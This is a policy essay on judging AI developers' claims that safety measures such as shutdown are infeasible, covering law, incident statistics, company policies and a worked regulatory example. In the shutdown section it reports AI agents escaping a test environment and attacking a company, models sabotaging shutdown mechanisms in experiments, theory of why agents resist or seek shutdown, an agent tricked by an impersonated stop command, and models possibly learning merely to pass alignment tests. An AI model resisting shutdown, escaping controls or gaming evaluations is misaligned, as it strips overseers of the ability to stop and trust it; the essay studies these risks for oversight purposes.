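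Critics of such reviews doubt that anyone can yet judge these claims properly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. If Cotra is right, many disputes about oversight will leave the regulator undecided, and a developer that has the burden of proof will lose them.

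Better access may resolve some of these disputes. In November, METR reviewed another section of the same report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research, and this time Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

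The public could see little of the evidence behind these judgments. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also noted that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. A regulator that relies on such a review should therefore read the full version in confidence and form its own view.

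## Judging a claim that shutdown cannot be guaranteed

An overseer who notices that an AI system is causing harm also needs a way to stop it. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents broke out of their closed environment onto the internet, and 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI could presumably have switched them off sooner if it had known they were responsible.

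A developer that says it cannot guarantee shutdown could mean any of five things, and only some of them are out of reach.

| What "shutdown" means | Who holds the means | Is it feasible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting one running system safely | The organization using it, the model's developer and the cloud company, each for its own part | Usually, if they have prepared for it |
| Cutting off users | Whoever hosts the model | Yes, though singling out certain users requires information about them |
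| Withdrawing a product | The company that offers it | Yes, if the company hosts the model |
| Recalling released weights | Nobody | No |
| Stopping a system that resists | Whoever controls the accounts, computers and power it depends on | Usually, but nobody can promise it for far more capable systems |

Cutting off all users can be easier than cutting off a few. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality, as a government order required.

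### Halting a running agent

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. When asked to send an email, the model only produces text, and the program, which has access to the email account, sends the message. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such a system: the model, the program's connections to other services, the computer that runs the program, the computers that run the model, the chips inside them, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and halting one can leave the rest of the system running.

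Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent has sent 40 orders and has 10 more waiting. If the developer stops the model, the agent's software may still send the 10. If the hospital cancels the software's login to the ordering system, it blocks those 10, but a person still has to deal with the 40 already sent. Cutting the power might destroy the records of which orders went out. A safe halt therefore has to follow a sequence of steps that the hospital and the developer agree on beforehand.

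A developer can truthfully say that its own off switch does not stop everything the agent has started. This shows only that the developer cannot guarantee shutdown alone, so the developer should also name the other companies involved and show that it asked them to agree on a shutdown procedure.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

A developer that has released a model's weights can take down its own download page, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. Perez points out that outsiders cannot easily confirm that someone has deleted a model, and that further training can make a copy hard to recognize. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 percent of them delete it when asked. Any of the other 100 could put the model back online.

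Stolen weights are just as hard to recall. A developer that promises it can shut down a model therefore also has to protect the weights from thieves, and from the model itself if it can copy them.

Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their license. This could shut down copies the developer has lost track of, but only those running on such chips. Perez found no law in force that covers chip-level shutdown.

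#### California's "full shutdown"

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill S.B. 1047, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies. But the model and derivatives counted only if they were "controlled by a developer", so the developer did not have to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's computer.

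Critics often described the clause as broader than it was. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that a mandatory kill switch would devastate the open-source community, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might delete. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among the points that opponents misrepresented, and the text of the bill supports this.

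Developers that release weights had a stronger objection to the rest of the bill. Meta, for example, argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers answer for what other people did with their models. The bill did require developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause catastrophic harm, and it banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. These duties extended to copies outside the developer's control, but they had a limit, because anyone who spent more than $10 million and enough computing power on retraining a copy became the developer of a new model.

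The bill was right to make the developer assess the risk before releasing weights. Nobody can recall them, so that is the developer's last chance to prevent the harm. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the computers of customers who used enough computing power to train such a model. That might have stopped some downloaded copies, but not those running on a few machines in an office.

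A developer that says it cannot recall its weights is right, but it created the difficulty by releasing them. It could have kept the model on its own computers, and it must have known that downloads are permanent. The remaining question under the test for self-created difficulties is whether it could have foreseen the danger that now makes someone want to shut the model down. Open release also has benefits. Much of the research on unlearning and interpretability depends on open models, and a hospital that runs its own copy does not have to worry that a company will withdraw it. For a model with little potential for serious harm, these benefits can easily outweigh the loss of control.

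### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor, also studied real cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80 percent. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241 cases, companies withdrew their own systems 76 times, government agencies intervened 58 times and courts 41 times. Platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A built-in technical cutoff, the nearest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32 cases.

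For the other 972 cases, Perez asked what could have stopped the system. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. Agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision, more often lacked the technology than the legal authority. The table breaks the cases down by type of system, with the totals and unused stops calculated from Perez's percentages.

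| Type of system | Nobody stopped it | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 728 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 162 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 82 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 972 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

The bottom two rows are the most useful for judging infeasibility claims. Even among agentic systems, the most common failure was that someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. A developer could not truthfully have said that a stop was impossible in those 47 cases, but might have been able to say so in the 30 cases where technology was missing.

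Perez classified no incident as impossible to stop even in principle, but counted stops that would have required new technology as possible. The finding therefore does not refute every claim that shutdown is infeasible. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the driver. Perez classified a stop as possible although the necessary hazard detection did not yet exist. Tesla could have argued that such a stop was beyond the state of the art, and a regulator could have replied that Tesla should not have offered Autopilot without a way to make such a stop.

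#### Weaknesses of the study

In about 80 percent of cases, the two models agreed on whether and how someone stopped the system. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent, and disagreed in almost 500 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.32 for feasibility, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez settled the disagreements with rules written after looking at a preview of 200 incidents but before applying them to the whole collection. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5 of them, so the two models evidently made the same mistake in some cases.

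The division between legal and technical gaps is less certain still, because Perez has no figure for how often the models' classifications matched. It also depends on a decision to treat harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to act. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is that software cannot reliably screen such content would reclassify many of the 506 cases as technical gaps.

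The database contains only publicly reported incidents. Cases where an engineer halts a faulty system before it hurts anyone rarely become public, so the true share of stopped systems is probably higher than 20 percent. The incidents are also a poor sample of today's agents. Half date from 2024 or earlier, and of the 30 agentic cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The finding that harmful systems often keep running is fairly reliable, since it does not depend on the contested feasibility judgments. The reversal for agentic systems is plausible but is based on only 35 cases.

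### What laws require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding duties or powers to stop something in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only three provide for stopping a system while it is running. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a license to use the system.

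The best-known shutdown requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Unlike the duty to build in oversight measures, this requirement has no technical feasibility exception of its own. But it does not define a safe state, which for the hospital's purchasing agent could mean anything from a terminated program to an orderly handover. Deployers, the organizations that use a system, must suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. According to Perez, no public authority may press the button itself, although authorities can order a system off the market.

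A developer could exploit the vague wording by arguing that no halt of a complex agent is perfectly safe. A regulator can avoid that argument by having the developer define the safe state for each use in advance, then testing whether the system reaches it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would go further. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Lieu's office, explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with two other senior officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. A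 company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

All four abilities are feasible for a model that runs on its developer's computers, so the developer would have little basis for claiming infeasibility. Perez praises the bill for requiring developers to preserve the weights and operating records when they stop a system, but notes that it does not specify the order in which to apply the four measures. The bill also has a gap for open models. Tom's Hardware reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that gives away its model's weights might earn too little from the model to be covered, although that model would be the hardest to stop.

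### Why it is hard to build an agent that accepts shutdown

These measures would be easier if AI systems never tried to interfere with them. Researchers have studied for years how to build an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown, and the problem is harder than it looks.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 how an agent can learn to avoid interruptions. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for each trip by a short route and 8 for a longer one. Its supervisor interrupts half of the short trips, which then earn nothing. The short route now averages 5 points, so the robot learns to take the long one. If it could disable the off switch, it would learn to do that for the same reason. If interruptions raised its score, it would learn to provoke them. Orseau and Armstrong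 found that some learning methods avoid this by estimating what each action would have earned without the interruption, but not all methods can.

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2025) deals with agents that have goals and plan ahead. Thornley proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some modest-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to stop a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

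A simplified example shows why. Suppose an agent ranks everything on one scale and values being shut down at 10 points, the same as finishing its current job. It has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button. If a job worth 12 points comes along, it will give up as much as 2 points to stay switched on. If only a job worth 8 points is left, it would rather be shut down and has a reason to press the button itself. Choosing a different value for shutdown only changes which jobs give the agent a reason to interfere. An engineer could keep adjusting the value to match whatever job is available, but then the agent would have no reason to keep the button in working order.

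Patience makes the problem worse, because an agent that cares about the distant future will give up more now to control what happens to it later. Yet developers want agents that can tell better options from worse ones and carry out long plans. Thornley has suggested giving agents no preference between a shorter and a longer life, so that a better job would not make them prefer one to the other.

Vincent Conitzer has proposed an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. As long as it is too weak to achieve this, it does the useful work people give it. If it ever becomes capable enough to defeat its controls, it uses that ability to shut itself down. Perez points out that this protects people only if developers then stop building stronger systems.

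These results describe what an agent would want under certain assumptions, which real language models may not meet. A developer can cite them to support a claim that it cannot prove its model will always accept shutdown, but not to excuse having no way to cut the model's power or cancel its passwords.

### What current models do

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Perez describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials, giving thirteen models tasks and then announcing a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish their tasks, even when the researchers had told them to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when the researchers moved that instruction to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to take priority over a user's.

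That figure is the worst case in an artificial setting. In other tests based on realistic, harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, less often than they misbehaved for most other reasons. Models also often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how often they resist in ordinary use. Schlatter and colleagues tested models from 2025, so a developer should repeat the experiment on its current model before relying on the results.

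Perez found apparent resistance in only two of the 1,213 incidents: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of a machine trying to survive. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents is better evidence of what current systems can do, but outside investigators concluded that it seemed mainly aimed at understanding the program that scored the agents. An agent can escape the controls needed to shut it down even if avoiding shutdown is not its goal.

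Agents can also be too willing to stop. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Attackers can use a stop command that anyone can imitate, so developers also have to check who is giving it.

#### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its own models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*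 (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

This is a sensible aim, and it commits Microsoft to a position on what a model should do when finishing a task conflicts with stopping. But nobody yet knows how well training on the code will work, and the experiments with system prompts are a reason not to rely on written instructions. If Microsoft or any other developer tells a regulator that its models accept shutdown, the regulator should ask for test results and ask what controls would stop a model that did not accept it.

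### Which guarantees a regulator can fairly demand

A regulator can reasonably expect a developer that hosts its own model to guarantee that it can:

- stop the model from producing output within a stated time
- cut off any user or program by canceling its access
- do both through controls that the model cannot reach or change
- preserve the weights and records
- bring each important use to a safe state that it defined beforehand, with a fallback for users who depend on the system.

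The third item matters most if the system might resist. A model's command to disable its off switch has no effect unless a program runs it, and engineers can deny that program permission. This defense does not depend on the model's cooperation, and a developer can test it. It is imperfect, however, because capable agents may find permissions that nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's did.

Testing also shows how strong a guarantee the developer can justify. If it runs 50 shutdown drills without a failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 successful drills, which automation could make practical. Adding a second control helps too. Two controls that each fail once in 100 attempts will fail together once in 10,000, but only if they do not share a weakness,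 such as the same administrator's password. Since a model may recognize a drill, some drills should take place without warning and during real work.

A regulator can fairly require a developer to assess the danger before releasing weights, keep records that let people repair an agent's mistakes, and repeat shutdown tests whenever a model becomes more capable. It would be unfair to require the developer to recall weights it has released, undo everything an agent has done, or prove that no future system could defeat its controls. A developer that claims even shutdown tests are infeasible should have to explain how it knows it can stop its model at all.

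## Deciding what follows when a claim is accepted or rejected

Accepting a claim that a developer cannot carry out a particular safety measure does not establish that the developer may release the product, because the danger that led lawmakers to require the measure remains. For example, an AI agent without a reliable monitor is just as dangerous whether its developer could not build one or chose not to.

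The regulator should therefore decide how widely the developer may offer the product based on the remaining danger, and separately decide how much time the developer gets, and on what terms, based on its effort and its part in creating the difficulty. A regulator that mixes up these decisions may allow a dangerous system because its developer worked hard, or ban a fairly harmless one because its developer made little effort.

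### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What the developer may do | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Full excuse | Release the product without the measure or a replacement | The remaining harm is small and no substitute would help |
| Substitute measure | Release it with a different safeguard | The other safeguard removes most of the danger |
| Time-limited exemption | Release it until a set date, while meeting research milestones | A solution seems within reach and the harm until then is tolerable |
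| Restricted release | Offer it only to some users, for some uses or without some functions | The limits remove the worst dangers and the developer can enforce them |
| No release | Keep it off the market or withdraw it | The harm could be severe and permanent, and no smaller step prevents it |

Regulators can combine these. For example, an exemption will usually come with a substitute measure. A full excuse should be rare, since some other protection is nearly always possible, and American workplace law already expects employers to look for one.

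Restricted release is easy to overlook when a developer presents the choice as release or ban. A developer could offer a medical model only to hospitals that check its advice, or let an agent draft payments but require a person to send them. Such restrictions work poorly for a model with downloadable weights.

### A rule for choosing

The regulator should first estimate the harm that would remain with the best substitute in place. Harm is reversible if someone can restore the victims to roughly their earlier position, in time and at a bearable cost. A mistaken bank transfer is usually reversible, but a death is not. Lawmakers should define "severe" in advance, because a regulator that defines it during a case will face pressure to tailor the definition to the company.

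| Remaining harm | Serious effort and no fault | Thin effort or a self-created difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Substitute measure, or a full excuse if no substitute would help | Substitute measure and a short deadline to comply |
| Severe or irreversible, but not both | Time-limited exemption with a substitute measure | Restricted release until the developer complies |
| Severe and irreversible | No release, unless restrictions would prevent the harm | The same, with penalties for any breach |

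In the bottom row, a developer's effort does not affect the decision on release, because it does not make the people at risk any safer. Effort matters in the other rows because developers will try harder if trying earns them better terms, and because a developer that has tried hard usually understands the remaining danger better.

Keeping a product off the market can also lead to deaths. Suppose a diagnostic model that nobody can explain would save 200 patients a year whose illness doctors miss, and would harm 5 whom doctors would have treated correctly. Refusing to release it would then be more dangerous than releasing it. The regulator should count what people lose without the product. In this case, a restricted release to hospitals with good second opinions would probably be best. The comparison is much less useful when the possible harm is a catastrophe whose size and probability nobody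 can estimate, and the bottom row is mainly for those cases.

A developer whose claim is rejected has to comply. The claim may still be true, since the developer may have lost only because it had the burden of proof, so the regulator should let it apply again with better evidence. If people already depend on the product, the regulator can first stop the developer from taking new customers and set a later date for withdrawing the product.

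### Napster's filter

In 2001, a court kept the music service Napster offline even though its operator said it could not comply perfectly. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. Record companies sued, and in February 2001 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Napster had to block the companies' songs once they had identified them, as far as its system allowed. Napster first filtered by file name, but users evaded the filter by misspelling titles. In July 2001 it went offline to install software that recognized the recordings themselves.

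Napster said its new filter was 99.4 percent accurate. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered the service to stay offline until it had made every effort to eliminate the remaining errors. The appeals court suspended this order a week later, but Napster did not reopen its free service. In March 2002, in *A&M Records v. Napster*, the appeals court upheld the order. It agreed that Napster could still improve the filter, and noted that the zero-error requirement applied only to songs the record companies had properly identified. Napster filed for bankruptcy that June.

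If users of a large service tried to copy identified songs ten million times a day, a filter that blocked 99.4 percent of attempts would still let 60,000 through. The courts could keep Napster offline without deciding whether a perfect filter was possible, and an AI regulator can do the same with an AI system.

But the case is a poor guide to how strict a regulator should be. Money can largely make up for lost royalties, so under the rule above a judge could have let Napster reopen if it paid for the songs that got through and improved the filter by a set date. Napster could also have offered only songs whose owners had agreed, and blocked any file the software failed to recognize. The filter's mistakes would then have annoyed users instead of harming musicians.

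### Two models withdrawn from everyone

In June 2026, a US order required Anthropic to separate users of two of its models by nationality. The company was right that it could not do this, but it could still comply by withdrawing both models from everyone, which it did.

The burden fell on people the order was never meant to affect. A regulator could reduce it by allowing a restricted release to customers whose nationality the company can already confirm, such as government agencies, while the company works on verifying the rest. Collecting data from millions of passports would create a valuable target for thieves, so a company that had not done so beforehand was not necessarily careless.

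Such a withdrawal can end because the government lifts or narrows its order, or because the company learns to sort its users. The measure has become feasible only in the second case. If the government lifts the order, the company will have the same difficulty next time, so the regulator should still ask it for a plan.

### A policy that dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made a broader infeasibility claim about its own promises. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, explains that the policy implied Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that promise.

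Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the safeguards for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, the company cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes SL5, the highest security level it defines, as "currently not possible".

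Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thought the old policy also distorted the company's judgment. Anthropic might have had to pause if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so its staff were under pressure to find that the model had not. He doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone into acting, since some competitors would see it as an opportunity.

Parts of Anthropic's argument are convincing, but the infeasibility claim is not very precise. Anthropic acknowledged that it had left its higher safeguards largely undefined, so nobody could test whether they were possible. The RAND quotation is about SL5, while the standard Anthropic turned into an industry-wide recommendation is roughly SL4, one level lower. The company had also introduced the previous set of safeguards at a reasonable cost.

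More importantly, Anthropic can pause without anyone's help. Its real argument is that pausing alone would do no good, or would even do harm, because less careful companies would take the lead. An invented example shows what has to be true for that argument to work. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2 percent chance of a catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent.

If one company pauses and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. The pause stops being worthwhile only if it raises the risk from each of the other four by about a quarter, to 2.5 percent, which brings the total back to 9.6 percent. That could happen if the pausing company would otherwise have shared safety research that the others use. But this is a claim about how competitors behave, and evidence that a safeguard is technically difficult does not support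 it.

#### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but nonbinding goals, risk reports every three to six months, and promises that depend on competitors. Under the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at a similar cost, but will not necessarily delay a release to do so. Anthropic promises delays in two narrower situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research: when it has a clear lead, and when all its competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk.

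Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its roadmap goals. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and must use outside reviewers only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic explained that no well-established organizations exist to do such reviews, but Williams and Freund reply that it could do more to help create them, for instance by committing to work with them.

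They still defend the change overall. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. They think openly dropping a promise the company would not honor, and publishing more about the risks, is better than leaving the promise in place. They also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

Honesty about a promise is valuable, but it does not settle what should replace the promise. In terms of the five outcomes, Anthropic gave itself an exemption with no end date. It set no fixed penalty for missing its milestones, and its main substitute is better reporting, which can reveal a danger but not contain it. A company may replace a voluntary promise on these terms, but a regulator should not accept them for a legal duty, at least when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

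#### Later versions

Anthropic has since strengthened some of these arrangements. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company might pause even in situations its promises do not cover. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, required the company to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. But it also reduced the number of employees who must see the complete report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

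The roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal to build an internal method that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target date was 1 January 2027, and the company reports finishing on 6 October 2026. This suggests that public goals can work without a threat to stop releases, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

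On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), though one day's share price is weak evidence of the long-term cost. Still, Anthropic, which had dropped its promise to pause, has now shown that it can hold a model back alone, and other developers will find it harder to claim that they cannot.

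### What one company cannot do alone

Some measures are beyond what a single company can do alone. A developer may need intelligence agencies to help it resist foreign spies, or competitors to share information about attacks. It should still do its share in the meantime.

A regulator should be much less willing than a company to accept the collective argument, because a government can impose the same duty on every developer in its territory, while a company cannot make its competitors stop. If the measure needs the government's help, the government should provide that help or accept that developers will have to hold some models back. Foreign competitors are harder to deal with, and a government that cites them should have to show that it has tried to negotiate.

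Joint research is the easiest collective measure to arrange. Suppose a safeguard would cost $200 million to develop and would be worth $60 million to each of five developers. None would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays $40 million for a net gain of $20 million. Each would still prefer to let the other four pay, so a regulator could grant exemptions only to developers that contribute.

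#### Amodei's proposal

Competition law can make companies wary of such agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the pace at which AI companies improve their models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
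2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for competitors, so other developers cannot plausibly call that step impossible for one company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the second step needs government support, and that Amodei asked Washington either to mediate the talks or to grant a narrow antitrust exemption. Constantin points out that since August 2025, EU law has required much of what Amodei describes, including documented testing and reports of serious incidents. That weakens any claim that such duties must wait for an industry agreement.

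In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company may gain if everyone slows down together. That is a good reason to keep any antitrust waiver narrow, though it does not make the proposal wrong. The waiver should cover only the sharing of safety results, with an official present, and should end on a set date. Outsiders should be able to read a summary of each meeting.

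The US government has already brought competitors together. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026) that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). But the commitments are voluntary, so a careful company can still lose ground to one that ignores the rules, which is the problem Anthropic described in February.

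Legislation could solve more of this problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory testing for the gravest risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic also proposed that developers hire independent evaluators, with a system for rating and assigning them so that companies cannot pick the most lenient. If this proposal became law, it would answer much of GovAI's criticism about self-grading. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

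The November essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so a pause by one company must be feasible. Presumably he means that it is infeasible to get everyone to stop, including authoritarian states. A regulator hearing this argument should ask whether the developer means a pause by one company or a worldwide pause, because only a worldwide pause depends on other countries.

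### Expiry, review and false claims

An exemption should end automatically on a fixed date, and the developer should have to prove its case again to renew it. If the exemption continues until the regulator acts, a busy regulator will leave it in place for years. Each renewal should require new evidence, since otherwise a developer can resubmit the same failed experiments.

Some events should trigger a review before the date:

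- another developer meets the requirement
- the developer releases a major new model
- the product causes harm of the kind the measure was supposed to prevent
- the number of users grows well beyond the figure in the application.

The regulator should publish each accepted claim, leaving out details that would help attackers. Researchers who know of a method can then come forward, and competitors have a commercial reason to show that the task is possible.

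An exemption should not take away a victim's right to sue. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect companies from liability. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a company excused from complying.

Regulators should penalize developers for false statements of fact, such as inventing an experiment or hiding a successful one. A developer that honestly predicts failure and turns out to be wrong should pay nothing, because otherwise developers will be afraid to publish results that disprove their own claims. For a deliberate falsehood, let *G* be what the developer gains from the exemption and *p* the chance that the regulator discovers the lie. The developer loses by lying, on average, if the penalty is larger than *G*/*p*, so a fine equal to the gain is too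 small unless the regulator catches every lie.

### One application decided twice

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that pays bills and moves money for 250,000 customers. The agent makes 3 million transfers a month. About 300 of these, averaging €1,500 each, are ones the customer never wanted. The government published a draft law on such transfers in June 2025. From 1 March 2027, the law will require a monitor that stops at least 98 percent of unwanted transfers before the money leaves the account.

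On 1 December 2026 the company applies for an 18-month exemption because its best monitor stops only 90 percent of unwanted transfers. It offers to make customers confirm every payment to a new recipient, which would stop two-thirds of the rest.

| Safeguard | Unwanted transfers per month | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor that the law requires | 6 | €9,000 |
| The company's monitor | 30 | €45,000 |
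| The company's monitor and confirmation | 10 | €15,000 |

Losing €1,500 can be severe for a household, but a prompt refund reverses most of the harm. The case therefore belongs in the middle row of the rule, where whether the company gets an exemption or a restricted release depends on its effort.

#### With a thin record

The company began work in October 2026, 16 months after the draft. It spent €100,000 on the monitor and €20 million on the agent's other features. It tested one commercial monitor on 50 unwanted transfers, and the monitor stopped 45. An engineer suggested in an internal message that the company add a second monitor that works differently, but managers refused because it would have delayed a new feature by two months. The application nevertheless states that the company tested every monitor on the market.

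On 1 February 2027 the regulator rejects the claim as unproven. With only 50 tests, the monitor's true success rate could be anywhere from about 78 to 97 percent. At 78 percent, 66 unwanted transfers a month would get past it, costing customers €99,000 before any confirmation step. The regulator also cannot rule out that the engineer's idea would have worked.

From 1 March the agent may prepare transfers, but customers have to approve each one. The company can keep its customers and its other features. If it sends transfers without approval, it pays €50,000 a day. It can apply again once it has tried at least three different methods and let an independent tester repeat the best one.

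The false statement carries a separate penalty. A serious research program would have cost about €2.5 million, so the company saved €2.4 million. The regulator estimates that it discovers one such lie in four, so the penalty has to exceed €2.4 million / 0.25, or €9.6 million. The regulator sets it at €10 million.

#### With a good record

Now suppose the company began in July 2025, a month after the draft, and spent €2.5 million. Nine people tried four methods, separately and together. In an independent test, the best combination stopped 1,800 of 2,000 unwanted transfers, so the true success rate is probably between 89 and 91 percent. No competitor has shown better than 92 percent, and the design records show no earlier choice that caused the difficulty. The company disclosed an engineer's optimistic estimate and used test results to explain why it was wrong.

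On 1 February 2027 the regulator accepts that 98 percent is beyond the state of the art. It grants an exemption from 1 March to 30 November 2027, half the time the company asked for, because the company's own research plan promises its main results by the autumn. The conditions are:

- Customers confirm every payment to a new recipient.
- The company refunds unwanted transfers within five working days.
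- It takes on no additional customers during the exemption.
- It spends at least €250,000 a month on improving the monitor.
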